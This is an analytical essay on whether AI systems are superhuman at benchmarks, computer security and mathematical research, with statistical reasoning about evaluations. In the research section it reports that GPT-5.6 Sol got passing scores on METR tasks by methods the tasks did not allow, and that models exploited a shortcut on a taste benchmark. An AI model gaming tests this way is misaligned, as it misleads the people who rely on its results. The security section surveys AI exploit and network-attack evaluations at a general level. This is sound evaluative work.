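The remaining inference, from one area to the others, is the least secure because testers favour areas where results are easy to score. Code can be run against tests, for example, and a Go game has a winner. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3 per cent relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. Desai and colleagues excluded tests that needed human markers or more than one exchange with the model, to keep their study practical. Testing whether a model can persuade a sceptical person normally requires both human markers and several exchanges.

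Tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. The same automatic check that marks a test can reward a model during training, so developers can let a model practise such tasks an enormous number of times. Researchers also keep the methods that raise scores on popular benchmarks and drop the others. Bean and colleagues point out that this gradually fits the methods to the benchmark, even when nobody trains on the answers. Record scores therefore tend to come from the kinds of task models have practised most, and are a poor guide to how models perform on other kinds.

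Chance adds to the problem. Suppose a system is exactly as good as the experts at 20 different tasks. Testers compare them on each task and call the system superhuman if a lead as large as the one they observe would arise by luck less than 5 per cent of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false "superhuman" result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A developer could announce that one result and leave out the other 19 without stating a false number. Testing five models on four tasks creates the same problem, since that also makes 20 comparisons. If the tasks were related, the chance of at least one false result would be somewhat lower than 64 per cent, because the errors would tend to occur together.

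Testers can reduce the risk of false results by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. Lowering the significance threshold from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent cuts the chance of any false result to about 5 per cent. (A claim about all four areas needs a different rule.) But only 16 per cent of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

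### How much a narrow result is worth

Some records still show real progress. The flaws in SWE-bench Pro, for example, can't explain away the progress on it. Even if the best models passed every broken problem, using the engineers' higher count, they would still have passed 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70 per cent. Eight months earlier, the best pass rate was equivalent to about 170 problems, or at most 35 per cent of the sound ones. Performance on the sound problems therefore at least doubled, although contamination may account for part of that. On ARC-AGI-3, a change of harness can't explain the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, because both scores used the same one.

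Sceptics who correctly criticised a benchmark have often been wrong about what would happen next. The human baselines on SuperGLUE were unreliable, but anyone who concluded that computers would remain poor readers was soon mistaken. In forecasting, language models went from clearly behind the professionals to roughly level with them in about a year. A flaw in a test makes the evidence weak, but the current model may still have the ability, or the next one may.

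A narrow result also counts for more when a general model achieves it without special training. Deep Blue's designers could build chess knowledge into the machine, but none of it was useful for other tasks. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. That approach could be useful for many other problems, although outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar the games were to the model. Desai and colleagues found agreement between tests of different abilities, which a common factor may explain. This also supports the view that a narrow result can be a sign of broader ability.

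How far a careful reader should change their mind depends on how often a model that lacks the wider ability would get the same result. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is superhuman in computer security as a whole, and then hears that it has beaten experts on a security benchmark. If the model really is superhuman in the area, the chance of such a result might be 90 per cent. If it isn't, the chance might still be 45 per cent, given leaks, unrepresentative tasks and selective reporting. By Bayes' rule, the reader's estimate should rise to

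(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) ≈ 0.33

Now suppose independent testers had announced the type of task and the scoring rule in advance, kept the tasks themselves private, drawn them from across the area, and included defenders who fought back. A model without the wider ability might then succeed only 10 per cent of the time, and the same calculation gives 69 per cent. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why the design of a test can matter more than the size of the record.

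The security result should change a reader's estimates for other areas much less. If that result would occur 60 per cent of the time for a model that is superhuman at persuasion and 50 per cent of the time for one that isn't, a reader who began with a 20 per cent estimate that the model is superhuman at persuasion should move to only 23 per cent. Their estimate that it is superhuman in all four areas can't be higher than that.

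## Are AI systems superhuman at computer security?

By late 2026, the best AI systems were probably better than most security professionals at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Nobody has shown that they beat the best professionals at either task. Computer security also includes carrying out a whole attack on a defended network, and defending a network, but there are hardly any comparisons between AI systems and people on those two tasks.

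| Kind of work | Best comparison with humans | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Ten professionals searching the same network; years of expert review of the same cipher design | Above most professionals, and possibly above the best in speed and volume |
| Turning flaws into working attacks | Experts timed on the same exercises; hundreds of human teams in contests | Above most professionals |
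| Attacking a defended network from start to finish | None with defenders who fight back | Unknown |
| Defending | None on equal terms | Unknown |

### Finding flaws

The most direct comparison of AI systems with human professionals took place on a large university's live network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Justin Lin and colleagues had ten professional testers and several AI systems look for flaws that an intruder could use. One of the systems was ARTEMIS, the team's own harness, which runs many AI agents side by side. ARTEMIS found nine genuine flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its cheapest version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

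One of the ten professionals still beat ARTEMIS, so the study is evidence against calling it superhuman. But the sample is small: if the ten were randomly selected from their profession, the share of professionals who would beat ARTEMIS could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. About one in five of its reports was a false alarm, a higher rate than the humans', and it struggled to use graphical interfaces. Most of the other AI systems did worse than most of the professionals, which shows how much the harness contributed. The models inside ARTEMIS are now several generations old, and it would probably do better with a model from late 2026.

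Reports from 2026 mostly count the flaws AI has found instead of describing contests with people. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted fixes for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control of it. Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company tried, including several major encryption libraries.

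These are developers' own accounts, but the scale is hard to dismiss. Programmers had worked on the kernel for over three decades and had either missed these flaws or not yet looked for them. No group of experts had the same budget to search the same code, so the large number of flaws found may reflect a search that nobody had funded before. That number is good evidence that AI is faster than people, but weaker evidence that it finds flaws the best people could not.

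A better case for the latter comes from cryptography, where some of the world's best specialists attack each new design before anyone relies on it. HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. HAWK has since left the competition, according to the security company Keyfactor.

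The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project, so the model seems to have supplied the idea that the reviewers had missed. But nobody knows how many hours those reviewers spent on HAWK, and Anthropic chose which results to publish. Human cryptographers also find serious flaws late in such competitions, as when they broke another candidate, SIKE, with an attack that ran in an hour on a laptop.

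Anthropic's second result concerns AES, probably the most closely studied cipher in use. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still impractical, since the attacker would need to have 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted, and it doesn't affect the full cipher.

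The AES work still depended on people to direct the model and check its result. The model's first answer was that no improvement was possible, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new and worth publishing. Devising the attack then took about a week, but two researchers, neither a cryptographer by training, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking will soon limit the speed of this kind of research. If so, many of the findings AI systems claim will be unchecked, and counting them will be a poor measure of the systems' ability.

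Anthropic describes the model's work as being at the level of top experts. For HAWK, that description is fair and perhaps too modest. But one success against a design that specialists had examined isn't enough to estimate how often the model would succeed. That would require choosing a set of designs in advance, giving both the model and the specialists a fixed amount of time with each, and counting failures as well as successes.

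### The cryptography statements of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four more papers, this time based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in 2024 to protect data against future quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the older encryption still in use.

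The new attack is faster only "asymptotically", which means that the number of steps it takes grows more slowly as keys get longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size *n* and the new one takes 2^(1000 + *n*/2). The new attack is faster for any key size above 2,000, but at a realistic size of 256 it takes 2¹¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, so it is useless in practice.

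Independent experts agreed that the attack is impractical. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes in use, it would take far more resources than older attacks that are already impractical. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three researchers said it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. One reviewer still called it theoretically surprising. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel expects people to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether improvements could ever threaten the standards.

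Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies did not name the affected systems. The agencies judged that the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat", but wanted government and industry to upgrade faster.

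Eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, issued a joint statement in support. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes their call for organisations to move to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on "something" that was "a big deal" but could not yet give details.

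The advice to move quickly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA is weak evidence that the undisclosed discoveries concern older methods. The government and the companies would be unlikely to give this advice if the AI had broken those standards, but quantum computers already gave organisations a reason to replace the older methods. Experts told the Associated Press, whose report WPXI carried, that the announcements did not mean current encryption was broken.

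If an AI system did find a practical way to break a cipher that cryptographers had failed to break for decades, it would be the strongest evidence yet of superhuman ability at finding flaws. The statements don't establish that this happened, because they leave out which systems are affected, how practical the attacks are, and how much of the work people did. They are some evidence that AI can outdo the best cryptographers, but the details will probably change that assessment a good deal, in either direction, when they come out.

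### Turning flaws into working attacks

Exploiting a flaw in a program is a separate skill from identifying it. Security professionals practise exploitation in capture-the-flag exercises, where a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, uses these exercises at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches the levels to experience, with ten years or more for the highest level, "expert".

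No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time a year later. But the label "expert" only describes the experience an exercise typically calls for, not how often people with ten years' experience succeed, which might be 50 per cent or 95 per cent. Without that number, we can't tell whether Mythos Preview does better or worse than an expert on these exercises.

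AISI's time horizons come closer to comparing AI systems with human experts. The institute timed experts on more than a third of its exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at a success rate of 80 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At that rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about an hour and a half within a year.

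The next two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, although AISI limited how much text it could process. Under the same limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The exercises can therefore no longer measure the upper limit of these models' ability. Because there are only six, a model that solves them all might also still fail at up to 46 per cent of similar exercises, assuming the six are a random sample of long ones.

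A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, with ten professional security experts, found a similar trend. The length of the tasks AI systems could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

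A long time horizon still doesn't prove that a model is better than experts. The scale is based on how long people take to finish the exercises, so an expert who needs ten hours for one has succeeded at it. A model that always solves ten-hour exercises is at least as reliable on them as that expert and may be much faster, but it hasn't done anything the expert couldn't do. Testing whether it can would require exercises that the best experts often fail.

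Public contests provide some exercises like that, along with many human opponents. In 2016, an automated system called Mayhem won a contest among machines and then entered the capture-the-flag final at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where it finished last of 15 teams. By 2025, systems based on language models were doing much better. Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, opened two contests to AI teams that year and described the results in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. The best AI teams finished in the top 5 per cent of about 400 teams in one contest and the top 10 per cent of about 8,000 in the other.

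A place in the top 5 per cent of 400 teams means that up to 19 may have done better, and in the larger contest several hundred could have. Many of the teams the AI beat were probably students or hobbyists, since anyone can enter. So in 2025 AI was better than most contestants but worse than the best. Petrov and Volkov estimated that it could reliably solve problems that took a typical contestant an hour or less. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's longest exercises suggest that a system from late 2026 would place considerably higher, perhaps first, but a ranking from a top-level contest would be better evidence.

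### A whole attack, without defenders

Real attackers have to connect dozens of steps across many machines. To test this ability, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

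Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average across all 10, so its seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. It also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 runs.

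Ten runs give only a rough idea of a model's true success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, nine successes in 20 runs would still be split at least this unevenly between them about 37 per cent of the time. The later version's success on "Cooling Tower" is another reason to think it was better.

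There is even less evidence about human performance. The 20-hour figure is an estimate of how long the work takes, and AISI has not reported how many experts would succeed if they tried. The model's price advantage is clearer, although the two prices cover different amounts of work. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 and completed only half of the steps on average, whereas 20 hours of human work at the $60 hourly rate from the ARTEMIS study would cost $1,200.

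The simulation's omissions matter more than the number of runs. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. Much of a professional intruder's skill is avoiding notice. If each of the 32 steps carried a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shut the attack down, an attacker who made no other mistakes would finish only 19 per cent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). An attacker who finishes 60 per cent of undisturbed runs would finish about 12 per cent under those conditions.

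AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and that its ability against well-defended ones was unknown. The ARTEMIS study used a real university network, but the security staff knew about the research and did not respond as they would to a real intruder. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, though no human team attempted the same intrusion for comparison.

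### What OpenAI's "Critical" level means

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities that call for stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 version, a model qualifies if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

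Neither condition includes a comparison with human performance. Intelligence agencies and elite private teams can already do both, so a model could reach the level while being slower, less reliable or less inventive than they are. A model that reverse-engineered programs better than any human but couldn't plan an attack might not qualify. The framework measures how much harm a model could do, which depends on both how it ranks against experts and whether anyone can run it cheaply a thousand times.

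Companies can also assign such levels as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", the level below "Critical", without having established that it belonged there, and in August it said it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. A company should act before it is certain when the possible harm is large, but this caution makes a risk level less useful as a measurement. Still, both conditions for "Critical" go well beyond what an ordinary professional can do alone, so OpenAI's decision is some evidence that Astra surpasses most professionals at attack.

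The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted in 2026 that advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. The agencies were forecasting how soon powerful tools would spread, and they did not compare any system with any group of people.

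### Defending

Defence includes finding and repairing flaws before anyone exploits them, and detecting and stopping attacks in progress. AI has made clear progress at repairing flaws. In August 2025, the US military's research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, where fully automated systems searched large open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about. No human teams took part, so the results don't show how the systems' repairs compare with a good engineer's.

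The thousand draft repairs for the Linux kernel suggest that such work has since grown a great deal. Someone still has to check that each draft fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else, and users then have to install it. Anthropic says that the people who sort, confirm and repair reported flaws are already struggling to keep up. Even if an AI system finds flaws faster than any human, a network may therefore be no safer for some time.

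Better searching also helps attackers and defenders unequally. Superhuman ability at finding flaws would not by itself amount to superhuman defence, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and its owners find and repair 95. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), so the attacker will probably get in even though the owners found far more flaws.

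Defenders have a head start because developers restrict access to their most capable models. In mid-2026, AISI found that models anyone can download were about four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The head start helps only if organisations can install security fixes in that time.

No good comparison yet exists between AI systems and people at noticing and stopping intruders. AISI plans to build simulated networks with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would show how AI attackers cope with resistance. Testing AI as a defender would also require human security teams to protect identical networks against the same attackers. The test would have to count the legitimate users that the AI and the human teams each locked out, because a defender could stop every attack by disconnecting everyone.

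## Are AI systems superhuman at research and development?

In mathematics, AI systems have solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades, and the best systems are probably superhuman at proving precisely stated claims. But research also includes deciding what to study and judging whether a result matters, and nobody has shown that AI does either better than a good scientist.

A research project has roughly five steps. A team that wants a longer-lasting battery, for example, first chooses a question, such as whether a new coating would help. It then designs an experiment, runs it, checks the result for mistakes, and judges whether the result is worth building on. Tests of AI cover the middle steps best, because testers can supply a ready-made question and score the answer soon afterwards, whereas learning whether a question was worth asking might take years.

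| Step | Main evidence | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Some of OpenAI's mathematical results, whose questions the model may have posed itself | Unknown |
| Designing the work | Solutions to open problems; two case studies in AI research | Above the best humans on some mathematical problems; unproven elsewhere |
| Carrying it out | Experts and AI on the same engineering tasks; time horizons | Faster than experts, and probably better than most, at well-specified work on a computer |
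| Checking it | Reviews of papers; computer-checked proofs | Better than typical reviewers at finding errors, but still misses many |
| Judging what matters | One benchmark; verdicts from experts | No sign of superhuman ability |

### Engineering against the clock

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

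Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time limit. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained less from extra time than the experts, who started slowly and kept improving.

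Those agents used models from 2024, and the experts' lead at eight hours has probably disappeared. METR uses the RE-Bench tasks, among others, to estimate time horizons, and by February 2026 the best model's horizon was about 12 hours. This is weaker evidence that the experts have lost their lead at 32 hours, because that contest rewarded steady improvement over a long period and counted the best result from several experts.

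### How long a task can AI finish?

METR estimates a time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *H* is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the one Epoch AI uses in its index. On a task as long as its horizon, the model's success rate is σ(0), or 50 per cent. If *H* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 2.4 hours or less. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a user can rely on the model for 12 hours of work.

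| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values predate a March 2026 correction that lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The correction hardly affects the trend, in which horizons have doubled about every three to four months since 2024. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the best models properly.

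Cheating has made the measurement even harder. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes got a passing score by methods the task didn't allow. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of counting them gave 71 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

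None of the three values is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting such runs as failures may understate its ability, but counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Only the 11.3-hour value lies within the range that METR trusts, and METR did not consider the estimates robust. The lowest value is the most relevant to someone who wants the work done, because a result obtained by cheating is useless to them.

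### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Epoch AI later found errors in the benchmark and issued a corrected set of 43 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

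A perfect score on Tier 4 couldn't prove that a model is better than the best mathematicians, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. Open problems don't have this limit. Epoch AI also has a set of open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left behind hundreds. They vary greatly in difficulty. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the ones that AI solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One had already appeared, with a solution, in a 2012 Chinese team selection test. In February, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four open problems by itself in a study of 700.

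Open problems give AI an unfair advantage because humans have, by definition, solved none of them. First Proof has the opposite bias. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians took its ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own current research, and they had already proved all of them before the test began. Experts accepted about five solutions from OpenAI's model and six from Aletheia. A fair contest would give mathematicians and AI the same new problems, chosen before anyone knew who could solve them.

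Still, so many good mathematicians had failed to solve some open problems that a solution is impressive however the list was chosen. Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the model's construction, which uses number theory in a way that many specialists found novel.

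In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials. It says that if such a function's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function stretches space, is constant and not zero, then no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output. Claude found a function in three dimensions that meets this condition but sends two inputs to the same output. Such an example is hard to find but can be checked with ordinary algebra, and other researchers verified it with a proof-checking program within a day. According to Liu, experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which this example leaves open.

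### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Liu reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which suggests a claimed success rate of roughly 9 per cent. *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, relays OpenAI's account that nearly every result came from one agent with one instruction, though some took several attempts. OpenAI also said that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

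If each failure used as much computing as a success, the whole effort would total about 12,000 hours of thinking, or 32 hours per family of results. Two of the manuscripts claim to prove the Haldane conjecture, a problem in magnetism that the physicist Hal Tasaki had worked on for nearly 40 years.

Mathematicians soon found mistakes in the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another 14. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but there may be serious errors that nobody has found yet, since checking one manuscript can take an expert weeks.

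About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, because without them outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem it can't solve.

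Liu and his collaborators ran their own AI checking tool on 11 of OpenAI's manuscripts and found mistakes in every one. Since Liu helped build the tool, an independent check would be more convincing. The count also doesn't show how many of the 11 results are wrong, because a mistake in a proof can range from an easily repaired slip to a gap that invalidates the conclusion.

The release could be extraordinary even if many of its results are wrong. If only a quarter of the 372 families hold up, one system has produced about 93 new results in fields from number theory to mathematical physics, and no mathematician works at research level in so many fields. That count doesn't measure how important or original the results are. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the families for new methods, as distinct from new combinations of established ones. His judgements of novelty are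 provisional and sometimes mixed.

Researchers and OpenAI also disagree about whose ideas these systems use. Some researchers suspected that key ideas in ten results OpenAI released in August came from their own unpublished work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that its system generated the mathematical arguments and that staff helped with the manuscripts and Lean proofs. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge made a similar complaint about a later result on fluid flow, which OpenAI denied. If a model took the main idea of a proof from somebody's notes, the proof would be much weaker evidence of research ability.

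### What a computer-checked proof establishes

The fluid-flow result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow driven by an outside force can develop infinite values in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, for a total of about 880,000 hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would take about 440 years to work that many hours, so the result depended on the number of agents as well as their skill.

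The proof came with Lean code, but a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs. Lean can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but people still have to confirm that those definitions mean what mathematicians intended.

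This matters even more for OpenAI's claim of 26 October about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. At first it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who released it about a month later. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit rejected OpenAI's description of the material. He pointed out that what OpenAI called a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. The committee's published assessments mostly cover whether the Lean code matches the claims in words, and some are highly incomplete.

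OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Genewein and colleagues list this and a similar result from Claude as "candidate refutations". On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same day, he and Buckmaster posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Liu reports that nobody has independently checked the Navier–Stokes proof, and mentions no outside confirmation of the Riemann proof.

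The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is reportedly 17 million lines of Lean. That length is manageable because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state and the computer checks the rest. If the statement is right and the code runs without hidden assumptions, the proof is almost certainly correct, even if nobody understands it. The Yang–Mills result requires long definitions that experts may dispute, so Lean provides less assurance there.

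Even without these unsettled claims, the case for superhuman ability at proving precisely stated claims is strong, because the confirmed results include problems that many of the best people in their fields had failed to solve. The case is weaker for any particular model working alone. Liu describes an attempt to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in geometry. GPT-6 Astra failed even with guidance from an expert, but succeeded without that guidance in 20 hours inside a harness that organises agents like a research group. Any superhuman mathematician is therefore a model together with its harness, and often with a human expert who chooses the problem.

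### When no program can check the answer

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result.

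Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail. If their work were good enough 70 per cent of the time, two rejections in a row would still happen 9 per cent of the time. The judges had also spent months on their own answers and may have favoured their own approach. But the two rejections fit the results from RE-Bench and the time-horizon measurements, where agents do well once somebody has defined success. In these two studies, the agents had to decide which experiments would answer the question and what the results meant.

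In laboratory science, the AI's contribution is even harder to separate from everyone else's. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Benchmarks in the natural sciences suggest that models are improving rapidly at the parts of research that need no laboratory. One materials science benchmark covers the work from proposing a material to analysing its properties. One of its designers, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, said he was "bewildered" by how well models did on some of his most complex tasks. This is one person's impression, and it is stronger evidence that models have improved quickly than that they outperform materials scientists.

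### Finding errors and judging importance

AI is already useful for checking research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that AI reviewers find more than 50 per cent of the major errors in papers, compared with 27 per cent for human reviewers, and that newer models have widened the gap. Human reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, so these figures don't show what the best expert could find in a full week. They also don't show that the AI's findings are more useful, since a reviewer can find many errors and miss the most important one.

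Models also miss errors even when they have many chances to find them. In a number theory case that Liu describes, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed a proof over 12 rounds and found no errors. His team's tool, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, then found one, even though it used an older model.

The ability to choose good questions and recognise important answers is often called research taste. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests it for AI safety research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, scores have fallen over time once testers remove a shortcut that models could exploit, and some models now do worse than chance. A model with no taste would score at about chance. A model scores below chance only if its answers consistently differ from the answer key, so newer models may apply different standards from the researchers who wrote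 the key. Either way, the benchmark provides no evidence of superhuman taste.

OpenAI's manuscripts contain weak evidence that AI can choose research questions. Some of the problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had come up with them rather than anyone at the company. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI can already come up with questions that lead to new results, but it is unclear how many of its questions are worth answering.

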